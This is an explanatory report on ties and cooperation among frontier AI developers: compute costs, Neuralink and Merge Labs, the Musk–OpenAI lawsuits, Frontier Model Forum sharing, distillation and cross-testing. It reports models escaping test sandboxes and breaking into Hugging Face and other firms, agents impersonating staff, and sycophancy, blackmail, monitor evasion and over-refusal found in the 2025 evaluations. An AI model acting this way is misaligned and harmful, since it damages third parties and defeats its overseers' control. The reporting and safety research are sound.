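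The best evidence of influence comes from Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. An earlier case concerned safety more directly. The two companies had set up a joint board to approve major releases, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine with GPT-4 in India without waiting for that board's approval. Microsoft denied this at first and later confirmed it. Microsoft could do this because it had the model itself, and a company that only rents out chips would not automatically have that power.

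In theory, a supplier could use its influence to make a lab more careful, for example by refusing chips to one that skipped its safety tests. There is no well-documented case of a cloud company doing this to a leading developer. Such a case would be hard to spot, because the full contracts aren't public and neither side has much reason to disclose a private threat. The evidence supports the claim that suppliers can influence a lab, and that Microsoft did, but it doesn't show that Google or Amazon has changed a safety decision at Anthropic.

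### Do compute bills push labs to release early?

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments add up to roughly $895.4 billion, and computing power and the facilities to run it account for almost the whole sum (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months from 30 September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Its customers have made no comparable commitment and can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). This probably affects managers' decisions about when to release a model.

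The effect is less direct than it looks, though. If Anthropic delayed a model by three weeks for extra tests, about $4 billion of its commitments would fall due in that time, with or without the delay. Anthropic would lose the additional profit the new model would have earned, plus any customers who left for good. It would keep earning money from its existing models in the meantime.

Fixed bills add to the pressure in other ways. A lab that is close to running out of money can't afford to lose even a few weeks of extra sales. Chips may sit idle if too few customers want the old model. Investors may also make their funding conditional on growth, as Google does. A long delay could cause Anthropic to miss the revenue targets for Google's remaining financing. These targets are the clearest contractual link between Anthropic's pace and its funding. Anthropic says it has comfortably met such targets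 in the past.

None of these pressures looks severe for Anthropic now. Before the IPO brought in more, its cash and short-term investments were almost twice its commitments for the next year, and it has too few chips for its customers rather than too many. That could change as more hardware arrives. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, about one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI may be less able to absorb these pressures, but its accounts aren't public.

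Dario Amodei promised after the IPO that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its models safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He had an obvious interest in saying so. More persuasively, Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it had paused AI training for a month, when it had already signed many of these contracts. But a lab can pause training without delaying a product, so this is only indirect evidence about releases.

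To test the claim properly, researchers would need to know when each lab planned to release its models, when it released them, why the dates changed and how much compute its safety teams received. Anthropic treats compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the pool.

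## Neuralink, xAI and the dispute between Musk and OpenAI

Contracts for chips and cloud services connect most of the leading developers, but OpenAI is connected to Elon Musk's companies mainly by a shared past and several lawsuits. Musk co-founded OpenAI, founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, and later set up xAI. Neuralink does not train frontier models, but Musk founded it partly in response to the dangers of AI, and OpenAI has since funded a competitor.

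### What Neuralink makes

Neuralink makes a *brain-computer interface*, a device that turns brain activity into commands for a computer. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that surgeons place the company's N1 implant in the skull and a robot inserts flexible threads of electrodes into the brain. In most participants, the electrodes record from areas that control the hands and arms. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, software learns which signals go with which movement and moves a cursor to match. Neuralink says that after a few minutes people stop thinking about the hand and think only about moving the cursor.

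The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024, and some of its threads later pulled back from where the robot had placed them. Neuralink made changes and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, as Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports from the company's posts. Several participants have matched the roughly 8 to 10 bits of information per second that an able-bodied person conveys with a mouse. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Neuralink also says the device has caused no serious adverse events. All these figures come from the company and describe a small number of people.

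Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a *pivotal trial*, a late-stage study that supplies the main evidence for approval. The implant is still experimental. Another trial, VOICE, tests whether the implant can turn intended speech into text or a synthetic voice. NDTV's *Speech-Impaired Man Uses Brain Implant To Say "I Love You", Video Viral* (2026) describes a video Neuralink released in September, in which a participant uses the implant to tell his partner "I love you".

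### Would a faster connection make AI safer?

Musk explained his reasoning to the writer Tim Urban, who published it in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017). People take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly, by talking or typing. Computers have no such limit, so Musk expected people to fall far behind advanced AI. A fast enough interface could make AI work like part of a person's mind. If many people had one, he argued, they could keep up with AI, and no single person or company would control it. OpenAI had expressed a similar hope in its launch statement, that AI would be "an extension of individual human wills".

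The main objection is that a faster interface doesn't make an AI system safe. If a model has learned to hide its mistakes from the people who check its work, a user with an implant would receive the same misleading report sooner. An interface that could also send signals into the brain might make things worse by giving a harmful system a new way to influence its user.

It is also unclear how much faster people could become. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human thought and action run at about 10 bits per second across many tasks, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube. They predicted that an implant wouldn't beat this limit. Neuralink's results so far are consistent with their prediction but don't confirm it, because the hardware may improve.

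Even a large gain in the speed at which people give instructions would matter little if AI systems do long tasks alone. At 40 words a minute, a 20-word instruction takes 30 seconds. If the system then works for an hour, doubling the person's speed saves 15 seconds, and the person still has to check an hour's work. A developer racing its competitors also has a reason to cut that check if it slows the system down.

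Faster communication might still help someone notice a problem and interrupt. But many people would need to be able to use the interface before AI became dangerous, and Neuralink has only a few dozen participants, all with serious disabilities. The medical case for the implant is much stronger than the AI safety case and doesn't depend on it.

### Neuralink's links with AI developers

For several years, Neuralink and OpenAI shared the Pioneer Building in San Francisco. In December 2018, ten months after Musk left OpenAI, Altman was still suggesting that he and Musk talk the next time Musk was "at Pioneer", according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published.

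Shivon Zilis had roles at both OpenAI and Neuralink. OpenAI describes her as a liaison between Musk and its founders in 2017, the year she became a Neuralink executive. She joined OpenAI's board in 2020 and left in early 2023, around the time Musk set up xAI. She and Musk had children together while she was on the board, so an OpenAI director had close personal ties to a future competitor.

More recently, Neuralink's engineers connected a VOICE participant's implant to xAI's Grok, according to Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026). The software decodes the man's intended words and passes them to a Grok agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. Neuralink has tried this prototype with one person and has released no detailed data on its speed, accuracy or reliability.

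Google's venture capital arm and Altman personally invested in Neuralink's 2021 funding round.

None of these links is an agreement with OpenAI or Google to cooperate on safety or research. Neuralink doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which is unsurprising because it makes medical devices.

### Merge Labs

Altman became a direct competitor in January 2026, when Merge Labs, a brain-interface company he co-founded with researchers in ultrasound and neural engineering, announced its launch. Merge raised about $250 million from investors including OpenAI, which also said it would collaborate on AI models for Merge's research. Altman therefore has a conflict of interest, because he runs a company that has invested in another company he co-founded.

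| | Neuralink | Merge Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a leading developer | Musk also controls xAI's owner, SpaceX | Altman runs OpenAI, which is an investor |
| Connection to the brain | Electrodes in brain tissue | Molecules that interact with neurons, combined with ultrasound |
| Possible advantage | Fast, precise signals from neurons near the electrodes | Wider coverage without placing electrodes in brain tissue |
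| Main difficulty | Needs brain surgery and covers a small area | Still has to show that the method works in people |
| Stage | More than 30 participants by November 2026 | Early research at its launch |

An electrode can detect a neuron's electrical pulse within a few thousandths of a second, but only from close by. Ultrasound can cover more of the brain, but existing methods mostly track changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons' activity by a second or more. Molecules that respond directly to neurons might reduce this delay, but getting them safely into the right cells would be hard.

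Altman's reasons resemble Musk's. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he wrote that a merger of people and machines was "probably our best-case scenario". The safety objection therefore applies to both companies.

### Fear of Google

Emails released in the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI show that fear of Google was a motive for founding OpenAI. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016, Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

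These private messages were written years before the lawsuit, so they are good evidence of what the two men believed, but much weaker evidence of what Google intended. The men also had motives other than fear of Google. Altman proposed making safety "a first-class requirement" and sharing the technology's benefits widely, and both men wanted a mission that would attract the best researchers.

In the terms of the Oxford race model, Musk's messages suggest very high enmity towards Google, and starting another lab added a competitor to the race. The founders bet that a more careful lab would be worth the extra risk. In January 2018, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and added that OpenAI shouldn't destroy the world in a close race. OpenAI made its promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that April.

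### The fight for control

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders thought they needed billions of dollars for computing power. They and Musk agreed that a for-profit company could raise the money, but disagreed about who would run it. According to the emails OpenAI published, Musk wanted to be chief executive with initial control, and Zilis reported that he would barely compromise on owning 50% to 60% of the company. On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a company to serve as the for-profit.

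Five days later, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They pointed out that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship, and said it made no sense to build a structure that would let Musk do the same. Musk broke off the talks. He then proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, warning in January 2018 that OpenAI was otherwise "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He left OpenAI the following month. OpenAI says he told its leaders that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one himself.

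OpenAI chose which emails to publish on its website, but some of them help Musk's case. When the talks collapsed, he told Brockman and Sutskever to start something themselves or continue as a non-profit. He wrote that he would give no more money without a firm commitment, because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. So Musk had been willing to accept a for-profit OpenAI under his control, but he told its founders that he wouldn't fund one they controlled.

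### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he claimed OpenAI had broken a "Founding Agreement" by giving Microsoft the benefit of GPT-4, which he described as artificial general intelligence, and that he wanted OpenAI to publish its research. OpenAI said that no such agreement existed. Musk's demand for openness is also in tension with a 2016 exchange in which he replied "Yup" after Sutskever told him that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as AI advanced.

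He dropped that suit and filed a new one in federal court a few months later. At trial, he mainly claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by using his $38 million in donations for something other than their charitable purpose, and that it had unfairly enriched itself. OpenAI kept restructuring in the meantime. It rejected Musk's $97.4 billion bid for the non-profit's assets in February 2025 and completed the restructuring later that year, according to Fortune (2026).

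The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. OpenAI argued that Musk had left because he "didn't get his way" and that he had never provided the $1 billion he had promised, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. In a November 2015 email, Musk had offered to cover any part of a $1 billion commitment that other donors didn't provide. The wiki also records that, under cross-examination, he appeared to admit that xAI had used OpenAI's models for distillation and called this "standard practice".

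On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he knew about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

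Jurors had to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form once they found that a claim had been filed too late, so nobody decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. The result doesn't establish that a non-profit lab may lawfully become a business in this way.

Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS. An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and the judge said substantial evidence supported this one. Musk would also normally have to wait until the court had dealt with the rest of the case. He asked for an early final judgment on the claims he had lost, but by mid-August the judge hadn't granted it and Musk hadn't appealed, according to a Chinese-language analysis on Mondaq. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk*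 (2026), published in late November, mentions only that he said he would appeal.

The remaining claims are about competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft harmed rivals by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing competitors and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. In June the judge said she doubted these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for fuller arguments before ruling. OpenAI has countersued, accusing Musk and xAI of unfair competition and interference with its business. They deny the accusations. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

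Musk's companies also have an antitrust suit in Texas, separate from the trade-secret case that xAI lost in June and is appealing. They claim that Apple and OpenAI shut out Grok and other chatbots by building ChatGPT into the iPhone's AI features. Apple settled in September on confidential terms. OpenAI says the arrangement isn't exclusive and has asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. If the judge declines, a jury will hear the case from 15 March 2027. Lawsuits like these give xAI and OpenAI a reason to be careful about what they tell each other, since it could become evidence. Musk has nonetheless proposed that rival labs review one another's models.

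## Sharing information about threats and incidents

A trick that bypasses the safeguards on one company's model often works on other companies' models too. A developer that discovers such a trick can protect its rivals' users by telling those rivals about it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have an agreement for sharing such information.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole, according to the forum's *Our mission*. The forum has the same American tax status as a trade association, although it says it doesn't lobby. Competitors' security teams may speak more freely in a body like this than they would to an outside watchdog, but the forum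 is unlikely to criticise its members in public.

The four founding companies also paid into a fund for independent safety research, along with donors such as Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the fund's size as more than $10 million. Anthropic alone spent that much on compute about every five hours in the first half of 2026.

For membership purposes, the forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can qualify without having the best model in the world. xAI is the most prominent American developer outside the forum, and Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are also outside it. It isn't clear whether xAI has ever tried to join, but it does cooperate on safety elsewhere. In May 2026 it agreed, along with Google and Microsoft, to let the US Commerce Department's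 Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

### What the members agreed to share

The forum first shared information on a small scale. It helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic was about to publish several *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and did the same with OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. It then spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what else the companies could exchange. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all the members had signed an agreement.

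The agreement has three categories, which mainly concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security | A jailbreak that works on several companies' models |
| Threats | Attempts to break into models or manipulate them | Details that help identify a hacking group |
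| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Test results suggesting that a model could help someone make a biological weapon |

The first two categories are fairly easy to share, because a rival learns little from a jailbreak about how good the model is. Capabilities of concern are harder to share. If Anthropic warns OpenAI that an unreleased model can do something dangerous, it also reveals how far its own work has advanced. In the Oxford race model, this kind of information can lead competitors to cut back on safety.

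Sharing is voluntary, so a member can withhold any information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use what they receive only for nine purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, Google could use a warning from Anthropic to design a test for Gemini or fix a weakness in its own systems, but not to make Gemini better at coding. This limit must be hard to enforce, since the same engineers may work on both safety and capabilities.

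The forum says it has legal and technical systems that keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell one another. It hasn't described these systems in detail. It has published summaries of the agreement but not the text, so outsiders don't know whether a member can warn only some rivals, or what happens to a member that misuses a warning. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers a mistake in a developer's own testing set-up, which mattered a great deal in 2026.

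### The forum's account of its first year

In February 2026 the forum reported that its members had exchanged information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data on *dual-use prompts*, requests that could have a legitimate or a dangerous purpose. For example, a question about how a virus spreads through a ventilation system might come from a hospital engineer or from someone planning an attack. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the forum also planned to test sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May.

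The forum's May 2026 brief separates three activities that people often confuse:

- *Information sharing* is a continuing exchange, usually voluntary, that helps companies prepare for future risks.
- *Incident reporting* is formal notice to an authority that a particular kind of event has happened, usually because the law requires it.
- *Incident response* is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it.

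A developer might not warn a rival about a problem if the warning could require the developer to file a report with a regulator. The forum therefore wants the law to separate information sharing from mandatory reporting, and it suggests that companies handle near misses and early warning signs through voluntary channels. It also notes that regulators could miss serious incidents if they had to read thousands of trivial reports. The forum itself has no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for a government workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

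These arguments are reasonable, but they also suit the companies that fund the forum, because those companies would have to write the reports. A voluntary channel works worst when a company's findings would embarrass it.

The forum says the shared information has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members. It hasn't named any of these improvements, and no outsider appears to have checked the claim. The forum could probably publish how many warnings members have exchanged, and how quickly they acted on them, without helping attackers. Until it does so or allows an independent review, the benefits are plausible but unproven.

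In June 2026, Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Export controls can apply because sending some kinds of technical information abroad counts as an export, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. He also wanted the government to explain when it might have to disclose information that a company had shared with it voluntarily. He advised politicians to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones.

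### Pooling information on adversarial distillation

Meserole said that guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable. To distil a rival's model at scale, a lab sends it a very large number of prompts, chosen to bring out skills such as programming or reasoning. The lab then trains its own model to imitate the replies, which saves some of the cost of developing those skills from scratch.

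Distillation can be hard for one company to spot. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might get through in a few weeks. The pattern shows up only when someone links the accounts, and a lab that Anthropic blocks can move on to ChatGPT or Gemini. If the companies share what they find, they are more likely to recognise the same customer under a different name.

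In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing such information through the forum. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Cybersecurity firms have long exchanged information about attackers in much the same way. But people familiar with the arrangement said the AI companies were sharing only a limited amount because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed.

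The companies have both commercial and safety reasons to stop distillation. The safety argument is that distilled models lack the original's safeguards and that Chinese labs often publish their models' weights, so anyone can run a distilled model privately, with no developer watching for misuse. Meserole told Congress that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would be ineffective unless the country also dealt with distillation. That seems too strong, since fixing a water company's outdated software helps against attackers whatever model they use. Still, a widely available model with advanced hacking skills and no safeguards would be dangerous.

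The commercial argument is that cheap imitations take customers away. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an anonymous source in the Bloomberg report. The labs would want to prevent that loss even if every distilled model had excellent safeguards. American companies may also distil models, as Musk appeared to admit in court about xAI.

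No one knows how much Chinese labs gain from distillation, which makes it harder to judge how much safety is at stake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published evidence on this. The newsletter Transformer made the same point in July about Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose abilities might owe more to its developers' ingenuity than to distillation. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* argues that restricting chips would do more for national security than preventing distillation. DeepSeek's chief executive had told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. But a shortage of chips also makes distillation more attractive, because distillation reduces the computation a lab needs.

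Blocking distillation could also make the American labs safer by lengthening their lead over China, since a developer with a larger lead can take more care. However, it would not widen the gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which release models within days of each other.

So the arrangement probably protects both safety and market position. The three companies may well have formed it for profit, since they lose money to the same competitors. A member gets much less in return for giving a rival a useful jailbreak, so detailed evidence of jailbreak sharing would better show whether these companies will cooperate when only safety is at stake.

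### Project Glasswing

Anthropic took a different approach with Project Glasswing, which gives competitors restricted access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to Meserole, Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking skill. Anthropic decided not to release it generally and gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

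The project's first partners included Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Nvidia and several security companies. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. It had reason to include competitors, since its own customers and staff are among the billions of people who use Google's and Microsoft's software. When Google fixes a flaw in its browser, all of them are safer. The project was also good publicity for a model that Anthropic would later sell to approved users.

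Unlike sharing under the forum's agreement, sharing through Glasswing is mostly one-way, and Anthropic decides who takes part. Anthropic did not name OpenAI or Meta among its partners at launch. OpenAI had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months earlier.

Both programmes have to balance helping more defenders against the risk that a dangerous model gets out. Within days of the limited release, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had used Mythos through an outside supplier's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). Restricted access also favours large companies at first. Small water, energy and healthcare providers are, according to Meserole, among the most exposed to AI-assisted attacks, but they seldom have security teams able to use such a model. They benefit mainly when a big supplier fixes software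 they also use, and only if they install the update.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 the public learned that AI models had broken into real companies' systems during developers' tests. The incidents gave developers an obvious reason to warn one another.

The most serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual protections switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for information that would help them on the test. They ran their own code on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems.

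| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees models reach the open internet from a test environment |
| June | OpenAI receives an internal alert, but the evaluation continues |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models did it |
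| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own cyber tests and suspends them |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three break-ins by its models, the earliest in April |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells the three organisations and the company that ran the tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| By 7 August | Meta has disclosed a similar case, and an additional OpenAI case is public |
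| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the Hugging Face attack |
| September | Google makes its own disclosure, and OpenAI reports six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models |

OpenAI's own technical report describes the early warnings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and reported it to the police before it knew the source. OpenAI took about ten days from the start of the break-in to tell Hugging Face, as the title of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* indicates.

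The Anthropic and Meta cases and OpenAI's additional case had a different cause. All three companies had used Irregular, a start-up that provides environments for testing models' hacking skills. A configuration error gave models internet access they shouldn't have had. Models from all three developers then compromised outside organisations, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In Anthropic's cases, Claude mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Irregular stressed that the models hadn't escaped from a secure environment, whereas OpenAI's models did escape in the Hugging Face case.

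Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into something, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. If Anthropic had carefully read 1,000 of those runs chosen at random, it would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A tip from another lab about what to look for would therefore have been very useful.

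The number of incidents at Irregular isn't known. The company published a review of what went wrong but gave no total, and it had earlier declined to say whether there were any beyond those its three customers had announced, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

### Did the developers warn one another?

Nobody has said publicly when OpenAI first told another developer about its problem, or whether it did so before its public announcement. In its July statement and later updates, OpenAI (2026) described contacting Hugging Face, as well as the maker of the faulty software and the owners of other online services where its models had got into accounts. It also named outside advisers and evaluators, but didn't mention any rival lab or the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI could still have warned other developers privately, since the forum's exchanges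 are confidential.

The timing suggests that Anthropic, at least, learned what it needed from the public announcement. It began its review two days after OpenAI's post and had identified all three incidents by the next day. An equally clear warning in June would presumably have led it to look then. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) refers to OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July and urges other labs to carry out similar reviews. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that AI executives were still publicly asking OpenAI for details on 24 July. This is weaker evidence, because an executive might have made the same demand after a brief private warning.

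About eight weeks passed between OpenAI's first signs of trouble and its announcement. A warning during that time would have been too late for Anthropic's April incident, but it might have helped other labs find their own problems sooner. It might not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI already had the information and carried on with the test.

The forum's agreement probably gave OpenAI a way to share what it saw in May. The forum lists hacking and "model autonomy" among the capabilities of concern, and about two weeks earlier it had recommended voluntary channels for early warning signs like this one. But the agreement didn't require OpenAI to use them. OpenAI may not have realised how serious the problem was, or may have preferred not to tell its competitors that it was losing control of its tests.

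Irregular was in a good position to notice that several labs had the same problem, but it isn't a member of the forum. Anthropic told Irregular about the three incidents on 27 July. Neither company has said when Irregular warned its other customers, and testing contracts often include confidentiality clauses that could make such warnings difficult. The labs could deal with this fairly easily by adding an exception to their contracts that lets a tester tell every customer about a fault that affects them all.

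The Next Web reports that the European Union's mandatory reporting rules for serious incidents may not apply to the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the model was an internal research prototype that it never planned to release. Developers test their most capable systems internally before anyone else can use them, so rules that apply only to released models would miss some of the most dangerous tests.

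Public disclosure seems to have done more than private sharing in this case. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests, and Meta's disclosure followed soon afterwards. A public post also reaches xAI, universities and the organisations that a model might attack, none of which can see the forum's warnings. But OpenAI published only after its models had done the damage and Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI's promise in September to report such incidents regularly. These reports could help if they include near misses and come out quickly.

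In October, after these disclosures, AI agents in an evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. The agents didn't reach any private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*.

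## Testing by rivals and by outside evaluators

A developer's own tests can miss problems that its staff didn't think to look for, and a company can carry on after a warning, as OpenAI did in June 2026. Outsiders might catch some of the problems the company misses. In *cross-testing*, a competitor tests the developer's models. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company, with access to its systems comparable to an employee's. OpenAI and Anthropic tried cross-testing in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 both began to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

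### The 2025 pilot

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their in-house safety tests on the other's models. Both published their findings on 27 August. The tests covered six models, which newer ones have since replaced. OpenAI's were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answered directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which reasoned step by step before answering. Anthropic's were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which could do either.

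Each company tested the other's models through the public API, and both relaxed some of the filters around their own models that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and ChatGPT or the Claude app might have blocked some of the behaviour the testers saw. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

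Both companies wanted to know what a model tries to do in situations that encourage bad behavior. They weren't estimating how often those situations arise.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic relied mainly on an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Researchers gave it 250 *seed prompts*, short instructions that each described something to test. The auditor then played the user, invented files and tools to make the scene believable, and talked at length to the model being tested. In one case it posed as a partner at a wealth management firm that wanted to push clients into investments with high fees. GPT-4.1 went along with this and recommended putting 55% of a client's money into shares and similar assets, including funds that triple the market's gains and losses, although she was a 68-year-old widow who needed a steady income.

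Each model's scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. That is roughly 52,000 turns, far too many for the researchers to read, so Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations. It couldn't see which model it was judging unless the model gave its own name.

The clearest differences were in misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests when the auditor's background instructions encouraged it. They helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials on the dark web, make improvised bombs and plan attacks on sporting events, usually after a simple direct request. Opus 4 did some of the same things, but often helped less fully and needed a more elaborate excuse. Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious. In a separate test, where an automated auditor chose its own lines of attack in 50 sessions per model, o3 did no better than the two Claude models,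 so even this ranking depends on the test.

Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear. In the worst conversations, a simulated user showed signs of delusion, and the model at first suggested getting help but started to agree with the user after a few turns. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. Even o3, which did best overall, gave a simulated cancer patient detailed advice on collecting evidence that an oncologist was poisoning them, and never questioned the story.

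The model o3 was also the most likely to refuse reasonable requests, doing so in about 4% of the conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. The scenarios were extreme, so neither figure is much of a guide to ordinary use.

Anthropic also tested for rarer behaviour. In a contrived scenario that gave models a reason to blackmail someone, o3 attempted blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to alter the scenario for these two models, so the figures aren't comparable with those for Claude. In another test, models had to complete a harmful task without a monitoring system noticing. The Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they worked better with Anthropic's testing software. Bowman and colleagues concluded that none of the six models was "egregiously misaligned", though all of them did something worrying in at least some tests.

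### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's half covered four areas, which OpenAI (2025) reported with many sample conversations.

| Area | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Users try to make a model reveal a secret or break its operator's rules | Claude did very well, slightly better than o3 at resisting users who contradicted the rules |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of scoring errors |
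| Hallucination | Factual questions, with no web access | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; OpenAI's models gave more right answers and more wrong ones |
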